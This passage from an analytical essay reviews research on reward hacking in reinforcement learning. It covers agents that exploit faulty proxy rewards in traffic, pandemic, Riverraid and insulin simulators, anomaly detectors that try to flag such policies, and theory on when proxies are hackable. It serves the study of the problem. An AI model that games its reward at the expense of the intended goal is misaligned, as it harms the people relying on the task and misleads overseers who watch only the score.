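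In the blood sugar task, the true reward is based on the cost of treatment and the proxy on the risk to the patient's health, though readers might expect the reverse. As the networks grew, the agents reduced the health risk but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues compared the treatments using average prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit after an episode of low blood sugar and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, and found that the larger networks' treatment cost more. The true reward fell gradually, without a phase transition.

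The formulas in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* help to explain this result, if the original ones were similar. The health risk at a blood glucose level of b, in milligrams per decilitre, is:

risk = 10 × [3.5506 × ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

This is zero at about 139. It rises to 25 at a level of 70, which is low, and to about 18 at a level of 250, which is high. An agent that minimises risk therefore has a reason to correct both kinds of error. (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also subtract 10 points for each unit of insulin in this reward, so theirs is not a pure measure of risk.)

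The cost formula charges $0.32 for each unit of insulin and about 13 cents for each five-minute blood sugar reading below 70. The second charge is based on the price of an emergency visit, and adds up to $13,500, or ten visits, for a patient who spends a whole year below 70. The formula charges nothing for high blood sugar unless the patient dies, in which case both formulas subtract ten trillion points.

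An agent that uses an extra ten units of insulin a day to bring down high blood sugar lowers the patient's risk, but under the cost formula it adds $3.20 a day with no offsetting saving. It could offset this only by also preventing about two hours a day of low blood sugar, which extra insulin tends to cause. So an agent that treats high blood sugar more thoroughly will usually lose true reward.

Many people would say that this agent had done its job. Later researchers mostly swap the two rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* all make health risk the true reward and cost the proxy, which makes the failure much easier to recognise. Laidlaw and colleagues' agents earned a median true reward of about −599,000, compared with −73,000 for a policy that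 imitated a conventional insulin controller. One agent in their study gave only slightly less insulin at a time than the controller's imitator, but its patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range because small differences in dose accumulate over thousands of steps.

In the 2022 glucose experiments, the agents protected the patient but overspent, while in the later ones they saved money but harmed the patient. Readers should therefore check which function is the proxy and which is the true reward when a paper refers to "the glucose environment".

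### Training time, finer actions and better observations

Pan and colleagues tried each of their three other ways of increasing capability in one environment.

Pan and colleagues varied training time in Riverraid, using the proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement. At first the proxy reward and the true reward rose together, but further training on the proxy lowered the true reward. The table has "no" for this proxy, so a "no" doesn't rule out a fall in true reward with longer training.

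In the traffic environment, they varied how precisely the agent could set its cars' acceleration by rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size ε. With an ε of 0.5, for example, a choice of 0.6 becomes 0.5. They kept the size of the network fixed. As ε shrank, giving the agent finer control, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell.

In the pandemic simulator, the agent learns about infections only through tests. One experiment varied how much the agent could observe by raising the rate at which the simulator tests people at random. The proxy reward left out political cost. With more testing, the agents earned about the same proxy reward and slightly less true reward.

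All three checks agree with the results for network size, but they are weaker evidence. Each covers a single environment, and the effect of more testing was small. In two of the checks the agents also gained little or no proxy reward, so they had not clearly become better at exploiting the proxy. Perhaps many policies score about equally well on it, and better control or information changes which one an agent learns. That would still be a problem for a designer who watches only the proxy reward, because the score would stay level while the agent's behaviour got worse.

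## Does the type of error predict whether an agent fails?

The nine results seem to depend on the type of error. As the networks grew, the true reward fell under one of the four misweighting proxies, three of the four ontological proxies and the only scope proxy. Phase transitions occurred under one misweighting proxy, two ontological proxies and the scope proxy. A designer might conclude that wrong weights usually do little harm, unlike wrong quantities.

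The table shows how many proxies of each type lowered the true reward in each environment.

| | Traffic | COVID-19 | Riverraid | Blood glucose | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | – | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Scope | 1 of 1 | – | – | – | 1 of 1 |
| All | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 5 of 9 |

Pan and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and the cases are too few to support it. Excluding the single scope error, four of the remaining eight proxies lowered the true reward. If the type of error made no difference, those four failures could fall on any of the eight proxies, giving 70 equally likely arrangements. In 34 of them, the split between misweighting and ontological errors is at least as uneven as the observed one. Fisher's exact test therefore gives a two-sided p-value of 34/70, or about 0.49,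 meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about half the time by chance. Only a perfect split, with every ontological proxy failing and no misweighting proxy failing, would have brought the p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The environment predicts the outcome about as well as the type of error does, and the two are confounded. The glucose simulator had only an ontological proxy, so there is no misweighting proxy to compare its failure with. No proxy failed in Riverraid, which leaves traffic and COVID-19 for comparing the two types. The ontological proxy failed in both. But two of the three misweighting and ontological proxies combined failed in traffic, and one of the two failed in COVID-19. If failures were assigned at random within each environment, the ontological proxy would fail in both with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

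The size of the error matters too. On the invented road, cutting the weight on acceleration from 10 to 5 did no harm, but cutting it to 2 changed the agent's plan. Researchers can choose how severe a misweighting error is, so the "1 of 4" result partly depends on how far Pan and colleagues moved the weights. Leaving out political cost is equivalent to setting its weight to zero. If we counted that omission as an extreme misweighting instead of an ontological error, the tally would be 2 of 5 for misweighting and 2 of 3 for ontological errors.

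A fairer test would compare many proxies of each type in one environment, matched for severity. It is not obvious how to match them, since nobody has a common scale for comparing a halved weight with rewarding speed instead of commute time.

### How firm are the individual verdicts?

There are so few cases that changing one verdict would alter the tally a good deal. The Riverraid misweighting proxy is marked "no" because larger networks did not lose true reward, but it could arguably be a "yes" because longer training on a proxy with the same fault did lower true reward. That change would make the count 2 of 4 against 3 of 4.

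The two Riverraid results may come from slightly different rewards. In their summary table, Pan and colleagues describe the objective as scoring points while moving smoothly, but in the passage on training time, they describe the true reward as surviving as many frames as possible while moving smoothly. The training-time experiment may also have been added later, because their 2021 workshop abstract lists only network size, action resolution and observation noise as the capabilities they varied.

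Chance in training is another source of uncertainty. A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's starting parameters, and two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce agents that behave differently. Pan and colleagues do not mention seeds. For the policies in their monitoring benchmark, they averaged the true reward over 5 to 32 episodes, which evens out chance variation between episodes but not between training runs.

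Laidlaw and colleagues trained five agents per setting, and one of their traffic results suggests how much the random seed can matter. With a penalty for straying far from ordinary human driving, the agents' median true reward was −1,340, but the standard deviation was 22,600. Four runs near the median and one near −58,000 would produce that spread, and agents that blocked the ramp in the same study had a median of about −57,400. Probably one of the five agents learned to block the ramp and the other four, trained with identical settings, did not.

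If Pan and colleagues trained only one agent of each size, an accident like this at a single size could be mistaken for an effect of capability. Accidents would be a less plausible explanation if several larger networks all failed and the smaller ones all succeeded.

### Correlation as a rival predictor

Pan and colleagues measured how strongly the proxy reward correlates with the true reward, which might predict failure better than the type of error does. They wondered whether agents hack only proxies that were weakly correlated with the true reward from the start. For a given network size, they took one snapshot of the agent from the first 1% of training and another from the point where it earned the most proxy reward. They ran 30 episodes and calculated the Pearson correlation between the two rewards, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation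 and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises.

The proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation in most cases, yet agents hacked some of these proxies anyway. The correlation was lower for trained agents than for early ones, but still high. Only the proxy that replaced commute time with average speed in the merge network had a negative correlation.

Pan and colleagues report that the most highly correlated pairs of rewards produced no hacking and the negatively correlated pairs produced the most. Judging by the names of the plots, their example of a highly correlated pair uses the proxy that penalises acceleration too lightly, and their example of hacking despite a positive correlation comes from the bottleneck network. A measure like this can at least distinguish between two misweighting errors in the same simulator, which the type of error cannot do. But 30 episodes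 give only a rough estimate of the correlation. By the standard formula, a measured value of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.7.

More fundamentally, a high correlation gives little protection because it describes how the rewards vary across episodes of a single policy, and training changes the policy.

Suppose the invented road has quiet days and busy days. With the gentle merge, the mean speed is 26 m/s and the mean commute 38 seconds on a quiet day, against 24 m/s and 42 seconds on a busy one. If the ramp cars stop, the means are 27.5 m/s and 59 seconds on a quiet day, and 26 m/s and 61 seconds on a busy one. Speed looks like a good proxy within either plan, because faster days have shorter commutes, but switching from merging to stopping raises the speed and lengthens the commute on both kinds of day. If an agent sometimes merged and sometimes stopped, higher speeds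 would go with longer commutes overall, which may be why the speed proxy's correlation was negative in 2022.

Laidlaw and colleagues give an exact formula for the correlation that their definition of a proxy requires. They take every combination of situation and action that the base policy meets, weighted by how often it meets it, with later occurrences discounted. Writing P for the proxy reward and T for the true reward of each combination, the correlation is:

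r = average of [(P − mean of P) / SD of P] × [(T − mean of T) / SD of T]

SD is the standard deviation, and all the averages are over the base policy's behaviour. Any r above zero makes P a correlated proxy.

By this measure, average speed is a good proxy for commute time. When Laidlaw and colleagues used a standard model of human driving as the base policy, higher speeds went with shorter commutes. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation for nominally the same pair of rewards, but they compared whole episodes of a learning agent, while Laidlaw and colleagues compared single moments of human-like driving. The correlation between two reward functions therefore depends on the behavior sampled and the time span measured. A designer who checked the speed proxy against ordinary traffic would have approved it, and the agent would then have blocked the ramp.

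Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how far a correlation can be relied on. Measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations. Then, provided the agent never does anything that the base policy never does:

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the agent and the base policy behave. It is zero if they behave identically and grows quickly as the agent spends more time in situations the base policy rarely reaches.

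Suppose r is 0.8, so that √(1 − r²) is 0.6. An agent with a χ² of 0.25 that gains 0.4 on the proxy must gain at least (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.125 in true reward. An agent that moves further, with a χ² of 4, and gains 1 on the proxy has a lower bound of (1 − 0.6 × 2) / 0.8 = −0.25, so it could lose true reward. The correlation is the same for both agents, so predicting a failure also requires knowing how far the agent will move from the behaviour on which the correlation was measured.

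### Are some types easier to detect?

Even if the type of error does not predict failure, it might affect how easily a monitor could spot a failure without seeing the true reward. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, Polynomaly, to study this. It contains 74 policies trained on the four traffic proxies and on the COVID-19 proxy that ignores political cost. One author labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with that of the other policies, and the team left out the ambiguous ones.

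A detector compares an unknown policy with one trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable but not optimal. At each step of an episode, it measures the distance between the two policies' distributions of actions. It then summarises the distances by their mean or range. Pan and colleagues used two standard distances, Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger.

The scores below are AUROCs. An AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%.

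| Policies | Type of error | Problematic | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, merge | Misweighting | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Traffic, bottleneck | Misweighting | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Traffic, merge | Scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Traffic, merge | Ontological | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| COVID-19 | Ontological | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

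The two detectors that use the mean did best on misweighting errors, less well on the scope error and about as well as guessing on ontological errors. The detector that uses the range, however, scored best on the ontological error in COVID-19. Perhaps a government that tightens the rules too early differs sharply from the trusted policy for a few days and hardly at all afterwards, which would give a wide range but a low mean. If so, this detector's success depends on when the bad behaviour happens, which the type of error doesn't determine.

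These scores also rest on very few policies. The merge misweighting set has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which make only 21 pairs. The detector ranked 17 of those pairs correctly (81.0%), and a random ranking would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged policies that are problematic) with recall (the share of problematic policies that the detector flags). All three detectors score 0.824 on the merge misweighting set. This is no better than flagging all ten policies, which gives a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1 and the same F-1 score.

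The seven problematic policies in this set are also hard to reconcile with the main results. Pan and colleagues list two misweighting proxies for traffic, a harmless one that penalises acceleration too lightly and a harmful one that penalises lane changes too lightly. Polynomaly has one misweighting set from the merge network and one from the bottleneck. The lane-change proxy most likely belongs to the bottleneck, because the number of lanes shrinks there and the plot names link the bottleneck with hacking and acceleration with no hacking. If so, the merge set comes from the harmless proxy, yet most of its policies are problematic.

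This could be because the labels are relative: an author comparing the policies could have marked the weaker ones as problematic even if none had hacked its reward. Some policies may also have been bad because their networks were too small to learn the task, in which case the true reward would rise with network size and the main verdict would correctly be "no". The trusted policy for this set has two layers of 96 units, the largest of the five trusted networks, which fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. "Problematic" in the benchmark therefore does not always mean that a policy hacked its reward, and a detector that finds such policies may only be detecting poor performance.

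### What the reruns add

Later experiments in the same simulators provide better evidence that some of these failures are real. The table gives the median and standard deviation of the true reward over five training runs by Laidlaw and colleagues.

| Proxy reward | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the proxy but kept near the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: speed instead of commute time | −2,280 | −57,380 ± 3,530 | −1,150 ± 50 |
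| COVID-19: no political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −11.17 ± 0.17 |
| Blood glucose: cost instead of health risk | −72,600 | −599,000 ± 1,600 | −47,600 ± 600 |

In all three environments, the median agent trained on the proxy did worse than the base policy by more than twice the standard deviation, so bad luck with one seed can't explain the results. But Laidlaw and colleagues used only one proxy in each environment, and all three are ontological errors under the 2022 labels. The experiment therefore confirms that ontological errors can do great harm, but not that they do more harm than misweighting or scope errors, which it didn't test.

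The last column shows how much the outcome depends on training. These agents trained on the same faulty rewards, with an added penalty that grew with χ², and they did better than the base policy in every case. The type of error had not changed. (The figures are for the best of several penalty strengths, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify because they knew the true reward.)

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, whose method repairs faulty rewards, also used one proxy per environment, with the same substitutions and the same omission. They train a neural network to produce a correction, which they add to the proxy. The network learns from a simulated judge that compares episodes from the agent with episodes from a reference policy and picks the better one, following the true reward with some randomness. The training discourages corrections where the proxy already agrees with the judge. Where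 the two disagree, it favours lowering the reward for the worse episode over raising it for the better one. The agent then trains on the corrected reward, and the cycle repeats.

The agents ended up better than the reference policy in every environment, averaged over three seeds. However, much longer training on the corrected glucose reward eventually made the true reward fall again.

This method handles a missing cost and a substituted quantity in the same way, so using it doesn't require knowing the type of error. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed it to work especially well on proxies they call optimistic, which never give a step less reward than the true reward does. Leaving out political cost makes a proxy optimistic because it removes a penalty and adds nothing.

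Optimism would not have predicted the 2022 results either. Five of the nine proxies weaken or remove a penalty, so they are optimistic if the rest of the formula stayed the same. Two of those five lowered the true reward, as did three of the other four.

The glucose results from the reruns cannot be added to the tally as they are, because both teams swapped the 2022 rewards, making health risk the true reward and cost the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues nevertheless say their glucose environment has the same configuration as in both earlier papers. The 2022 paper may have contributed to the confusion, since its summary table lists the glucose objective as minimising health risk, while its text defines the true reward as the expected cost of treatment.

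Swapping the proxy and the true reward doesn't change the "ontological" label, because they still use different quantities. (If cost and health risk are different concepts, the label fits badly either way.) But the result was overspending in 2022 and harm to the patient in the reruns. A designer who knows only that a reward contains an ontological error can't tell which to expect.

Misweighting is symmetrical in the same way, because the weights still differ if the true reward and the proxy are swapped. A scope error is not symmetrical, because the classification has no name for a proxy that covers too large a domain. This would happen if the true reward covered only the cars near the merge and the proxy covered every car.

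## Why can a small error in the reward cause a sudden drop?

Suppose an agent drives a bus for a designer who cares about punctuality and comfort. We can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its average scores for punctuality and comfort, in that order. Under policy A = (3, 0), the bus takes every bend at full speed, so it arrives on time but throws its passengers about. Under B = (2.5, 2), it drives briskly but slows down for the bends. Under C = (0, 3), it crawls, so its passengers are comfortable but arrive late.

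The true reward gives both scores a weight of 1, so A is worth 3, B 4.5 and C 3. Suppose the designer makes a misweighting error, and the proxy gives comfort a weight of only 0.2. Under the proxy, A is worth 3.0, B 2.9 and C 0.6.

A weak agent can't steer well enough to take the bends at full speed, so it can only choose between B and C. It picks B, which is also the best policy by the true reward. A stronger agent trained on the same proxy can also choose A, which scores 0.1 more than B on that proxy. It picks A, and the true reward falls from 4.5 to 3.

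With a weight of w on comfort, B scores 2.5 + 2w and A scores 3, so A scores higher only if w is below 0.25. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.26 wouldn't change what either agent does, but cutting it further to 0.24 would reduce the strong agent's true reward by a third. One of Pan and colleagues' traffic misweightings was harmless and the other harmful, perhaps because they fell on different sides of such a threshold, though the paper doesn't give the weights.

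In this example the agent gains access to A all at once, but its true reward would also drop suddenly if its steering improved gradually. If A's punctuality score, k, grows from 0 to 3, the agent keeps to B until k passes 2.9 and then switches to A, and its true reward drops suddenly from 4.5 to 2.9. The proxy reward doesn't jump, because it is the same for both plans at the moment of the switch, so monitoring it would not reveal the drop.

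A still stronger agent might learn to take the bends both fast and smoothly. At (3, 2), it would score 3.4 on the proxy and 5 on the true reward, so the damage may occur only within a range of capabilities. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures that such a range, which it calls a "capability trap", exists for agents that can divide their effort between doing the work and manipulating the evaluation. There too, the agent's objective stays the same and only its abilities change.

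The jump requires a gap between B and A. Suppose instead that the agent could reach any point on a quarter circle of radius 3, from (3, 0) to (0, 3), so that it could always trade a little comfort for a little punctuality. As the weight on comfort falls, the best point for the proxy moves gradually along the circle. The true reward at that point is 4.24 for a weight of 1, 4.02 for 0.5, 3.53 for 0.2 and 3 for 0. There is no threshold, and a slight error in the weight barely lowers the true reward. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* lists as a research question whether the true reward falls smoothly or sharply as the proxy moves away from it. These two examples use the same rewards, so the answer here depends on which policies the agent can reach.

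### The same jump from a swapped or restricted measure

If both weights stay at 1 but a score for gentle braking replaces comfort, the error is ontological. For B and C, the braking score happens to equal comfort. For A, the bus hardly brakes, so it earns 1.6 for braking even though its passengers are very uncomfortable.

In the case of a scope error, the proxy measures real comfort, but only on the main road, which makes up half of the route. B and C are each as comfortable in the side streets as on the main road. At A, the bus earns 1.6 on the main road and −1.6 in the side streets, which averages 0, but the proxy includes only the 1.6.

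| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Comfort has a weight of 0.2 (misweighting) | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Gentle braking replaces comfort (ontological) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Comfort on the main road only (scope) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

Under all three proxies, the weak agent picks B and the strong agent gives up 1.5 of true reward to gain 0.1 on the proxy.

B is truly better than A by 1.5, so for all three proxies, the agent will abandon B only if the proxy overrates A relative to B by more than 1.5. Each proxy does so by 1.6. The misweighted proxy scores A correctly and B 1.6 too low, while the other two score B correctly and A 1.6 too high. A proxy that is wrong by the same amount for every policy does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant, and concludes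 that what matters is how the error relates to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

The condition depends on a difference, so making B less rewarding should have the same effect as making A more rewarding. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found something similar in small language models, which returned to reward hacking sooner when training gave less credit for correct solutions.

The condition also means that a large drop requires a large error somewhere. An agent that maximises the proxy can lose no more true reward than the proxy's error in estimating the difference between two policies. But the error can look small in the formula, and the proxy can be correct for everything a weak agent does. With the braking score, the proxy matches the true reward exactly at B and C, so testing weak agents would never reveal the fault. The misweighted proxy is already wrong at B and C, so a designer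 who could measure the true reward there would notice.

### Which proxies are safe whatever the agent does?

Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy is safe without assuming anything about how the agent learns. Their test for a hackable pair, that the two functions rank some two policies in opposite orders, is always relative to a set of policies. In symbols, with J₁ and J₂ for the average returns under the two functions, the set must contain policies π and π′ for which

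J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and an increase in the average proxy return can never reduce the average true return. Ties are allowed.

Whether a proxy and a true reward are hackable depends on the set of policies as well as the rewards. With a weight of 0.2 on comfort, the pair is unhackable for the weak agent, which has only B and C, but hackable once the agent can reach A. With a weight of 0.5, plans A, B and C score 3, 3.5 and 1.5 on the proxy, and the pair is unhackable even with A included, because the two rewards disagree only in that A and C tie on the true reward but not on the proxy.

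This safety disappears if the agent can act at random. Suppose it picks B with probability 3/8 at the start of each journey, and C otherwise. This mixture earns 3.56 of true reward and 2.25 on the proxy, while A earns 3 on both, so the two functions rank the mixture and A in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this nearly always happens. The only exceptions are pairs of reward functions that rank all policies identically, which they call equivalent, and pairs in which one function is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same average return.

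The proof is short for agents that can make a random choice at the start and remember it. Suppose a pair is unhackable and neither function is trivial. Some policy is then best under both functions, and another is worst under both. By mixing these two in different proportions, the agent can obtain any return in between. Take any other policy. One mixture ties with it on the true reward, and one mixture ties with it on the proxy. If these mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one function and loses to it on the other, which contradicts the assumption. They must therefore be the same mixture for every policy, and so the two functions are equivalent. (In the bus example, A ties with pure C on the true reward and with a mixture containing three-quarters B on the proxy, and 3/8 is halfway between.)

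The argument is different for agents that can't remember a random choice. A policy's average return is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If two linear functions never rank two points in opposite orders within a region that has some volume, they must increase in the same direction. The result therefore holds for any set of policies that contains such a region. It still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly the best for the proxy, or only policies with very little randomness, because both sets contain one.

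For a finite set of policies, however, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, provided the policies' frequencies do not all lie on one straight line. To find one, Skalse and colleagues gradually change the true reward towards a function that reverses the order of two policies, and stop when the two tie, as A and B do at a weight of 0.25. The original theorem omitted the straight-line condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds. The condition rules out sets of only two policies, whose frequencies always lie on one line. A proxy that scores two policies differently either ranks them as the true reward does, which makes it equivalent, or reverses them, which makes it hackable.

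The guarantee is limited, since the designer's own proxy may not be among the safe proxies. It can also cover very few policies. For example, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that their repaired reward is unhackable relative to a set containing only the reference policy and the optimal policy for the repaired reward.

The theorem applies however the proxy came to differ from the true reward. A weight of 0.99 instead of 1, a braking score instead of comfort and a survey of only the main road all produce a hackable pair, unless the proxy still ranks every policy in the same order. The theorem is therefore no reason to fear one type of error more than another. It also doesn't separate harmful errors from harmless ones, because weights of 0.5 and 0.2 both count as hackable, although an agent that fully maximises the proxy with a weight of 0.5 still chooses B. Skalse and colleagues stress that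 a hackable pair need not lead to hacking. Their definition even counts policies that are much better than the proxy suggests, and they remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the result to faults in the simulator, such as the Riverraid bug. Some policy will do better than another in the simulator and worse in reality, unless the simulator and the real environment rank all policies the same way or all policies are equally good in one of the two. The paper also limits the size of such reversals. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator's probabilities for the next state are wrong by at most δ, the two policies' returns cannot differ by more than δ/(1 − γ)² in both the simulator and reality. For a δ of 0.001, this limit is 0.1 when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and 10 when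 γ is 0.99. The highest possible returns are 10 and 100, so a horizon ten times as long raises the limit from 1% of the highest possible return to 10%.

### Why the true reward often rises before it falls

The theorem shows that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that training will move from the better one to the worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically how this can happen. It too represents each policy as a point, given by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. With finitely many situations and actions, these points fill a flat-faced solid whose corners are the policies without randomness. A reward function is a direction in this solid, and training moves the policy roughly along the steepest route in that direction.

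In the interior, the policy can move straight in the proxy's direction, which must raise the true reward if the two rewards' directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the policy reaches a face, it can only slide along that face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and the true reward may start to fall.

The bus example gives a two-dimensional version, a triangle with corners A, B and C. Suppose comfort has a weight of 0.2 and training starts from an equal mixture of the three corners, where the true reward is 3.5 and the proxy reward is 2.17. The policy moves through the triangle until it meets the side between A and B, where the true reward has risen to 4.36 and the proxy reward to 2.91. It then moves along that side to A. The proxy reward rises only to 3.0 while the true reward falls to 3, so the true reward loses 15 points for each point the proxy reward gains. The side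 is at right angles to the direction (1, 0.25), so with any weight above 0.25 the policy would have turned towards B instead. Karwowski and colleagues say that at such a point the policy "snaps to a different endpoint".

In a larger problem, the policy reaches many faces, and the true reward may begin to fall at any of them. A fall is less likely when the proxy and true rewards point in similar directions. It becomes more likely as training continues, because each step along the steepest route adds no more proxy reward than the previous step did, and usually less.

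To see how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks of situations. They drew pairs of random reward functions and blended each pair in different proportions to make proxies at varying distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. This figure isn't comparable with Pan and colleagues' five out of nine, because it includes falls of any size and because random rewards are a poor model of a designer's mistakes.

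The designer can also use the geometry to decide when to stop training. If the angle between the two rewards is known to be at most θ, training should end once the proxy gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector. In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it must guard against the worst true reward that the angle allows. In the triangle, it would stop the agent at the side whether comfort had a weight of 0.2 or a harmless 0.3, and with a weight of 0.3 the agent would miss B.

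Such a turning point need not be sudden, because the policy moves gradually along the side. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain smoothness conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases, and its curve is also gradual. Sudden drops appear when researchers compare finished agents, as Pan and colleagues mostly did, because a finished agent has usually settled near a corner.

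### Are the observed jumps real?

This mechanism can produce sudden drops, but the four that Pan and colleagues reported could have other explanations, such as how performance was scored. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that many abilities of language models appear suddenly because of the metric researchers chose. Suppose a model must get all ten digits of an answer right. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 80% to 90% to 99%, its share of correct answers rises from 11% to 35% to 90%.

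This explanation doesn't cover every case even for language models. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice tests with continuous metrics and still found a tipping point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues themselves allowed for some genuine discontinuities.

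It also fits the traffic results poorly, because commute times and accelerations add up with no threshold. It is more plausible for the pandemic result. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' formula, the political cost of a new restriction falls from 6.4 points to zero as the share of people affected grows from 0.1% to 0.5%. If infections double every three days, those levels are only a week apart, so a small change in timing could look like a collapse in the score.

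Watching the agents act gives evidence that does not depend on the score. Pan and colleagues describe a visible change in behaviour for two of the four transitions, both of which come from ontological errors. In one, the agent parks cars on the ramp instead of letting them merge, a difference in kind that no metric could have created. In the other, it brings in pandemic restrictions earlier, which is more a matter of degree. For the lane-change and scope errors, the evidence consists of scores and statistical distances between policies' actions.

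Observing two kinds of behaviour is not enough to locate a threshold between them. Researchers who train only a few sizes of network can't distinguish a sudden drop from a steep slope between two neighbouring sizes. Chance in training can also make a gradual change look sudden, and this is harder to rule out. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes, the models split into one group that had learned the skill and another that had not, with few in between, and the split remained under a continuous metric. As the models grew, the share that succeeded mostly rose gradually. A plot with one model per size could therefore show either a sudden jump or a steady climb, depending on the seeds.

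Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change. No model below a minimum size succeeded, and just above it a separate group of successes appeared. But that minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

Reward hacking could follow the same pattern. Suppose networks of five increasing sizes find plan A in 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of training runs, and plan B in the rest. The average true reward then declines steadily with size, from 4.35 to 3.15. But a researcher who trains one agent of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a clean switch, with every smaller agent at B and every larger one at A. Pan and colleagues' thresholds could have arisen this way. Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic scores suggest that just one of their agents blocked the ramp, so training runs may indeed split between plans.

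Someone who trains and deploys a single agent will get A or B either way, and the loss is just as large. The difference matters to anyone hoping for a warning, because training smaller agents could never reveal A if it were out of reach below a certain size. If A were only rare, twenty runs at the smallest of these sizes would have an 88% chance of producing at least one agent that hacks.

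## What do the regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial categories sort?

Garrabrant's scheme starts with someone who has noticed that a proxy and a goal tend to go together, whom Manheim and Garrabrant call the regulator. Every possible state of the world has a value for the goal, G, and for the proxy, M. The regulator can act only on M, so they choose a threshold c and allow only states in which M is at least c. Raising c is a simple form of optimisation. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse.

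Regressional and extremal failures require only that a regulator use a proxy to choose among the available states of the world. A causal failure requires the regulator to intervene and change the world, and an adversarial failure requires another agent with its own goal.

All four categories presuppose an observed correlation between a proxy and the goal, but a designer may write a reward function without ever having observed one. To apply the scheme to such a reward, one must first choose some ordinary behaviour in which to measure the correlation, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with human driving.

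### Regressional failure

Here the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so anyone who selects high scores also selects lucky ones. Suppose a firm tests its applicants, and each score is the applicant's ability plus their luck on the day. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where ability and luck are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The expected ability of an applicant who scores m is:

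mean ability + (m − mean ability − mean luck) × Var(ability) / (Var(ability) + Var(luck))

Var stands for variance, a measure of spread. If ability and luck both have a mean of zero and their variances are equal, a score of 4 implies an expected ability of 2. If luck has three times the variance of ability, the same score implies an expected ability of only 1.

A firm that expected an ability of 4 will be disappointed, but it should still hire the applicant with the highest score. With equal variances, a score of 5 implies an ability of 2.5, while a score of 4 implies only 2. Garrabrant therefore considered this kind of failure by far the most benign of the four, but also the hardest to avoid, since it occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are not identical. The 2017 post recommends looking for a proxy that tracks the goal more closely. If the firm also wants to know how good its new employee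 is, it can choose the applicant with one test and estimate their ability with a second, in which luck is independent of the first, as machine learning researchers do when they set aside data for testing.

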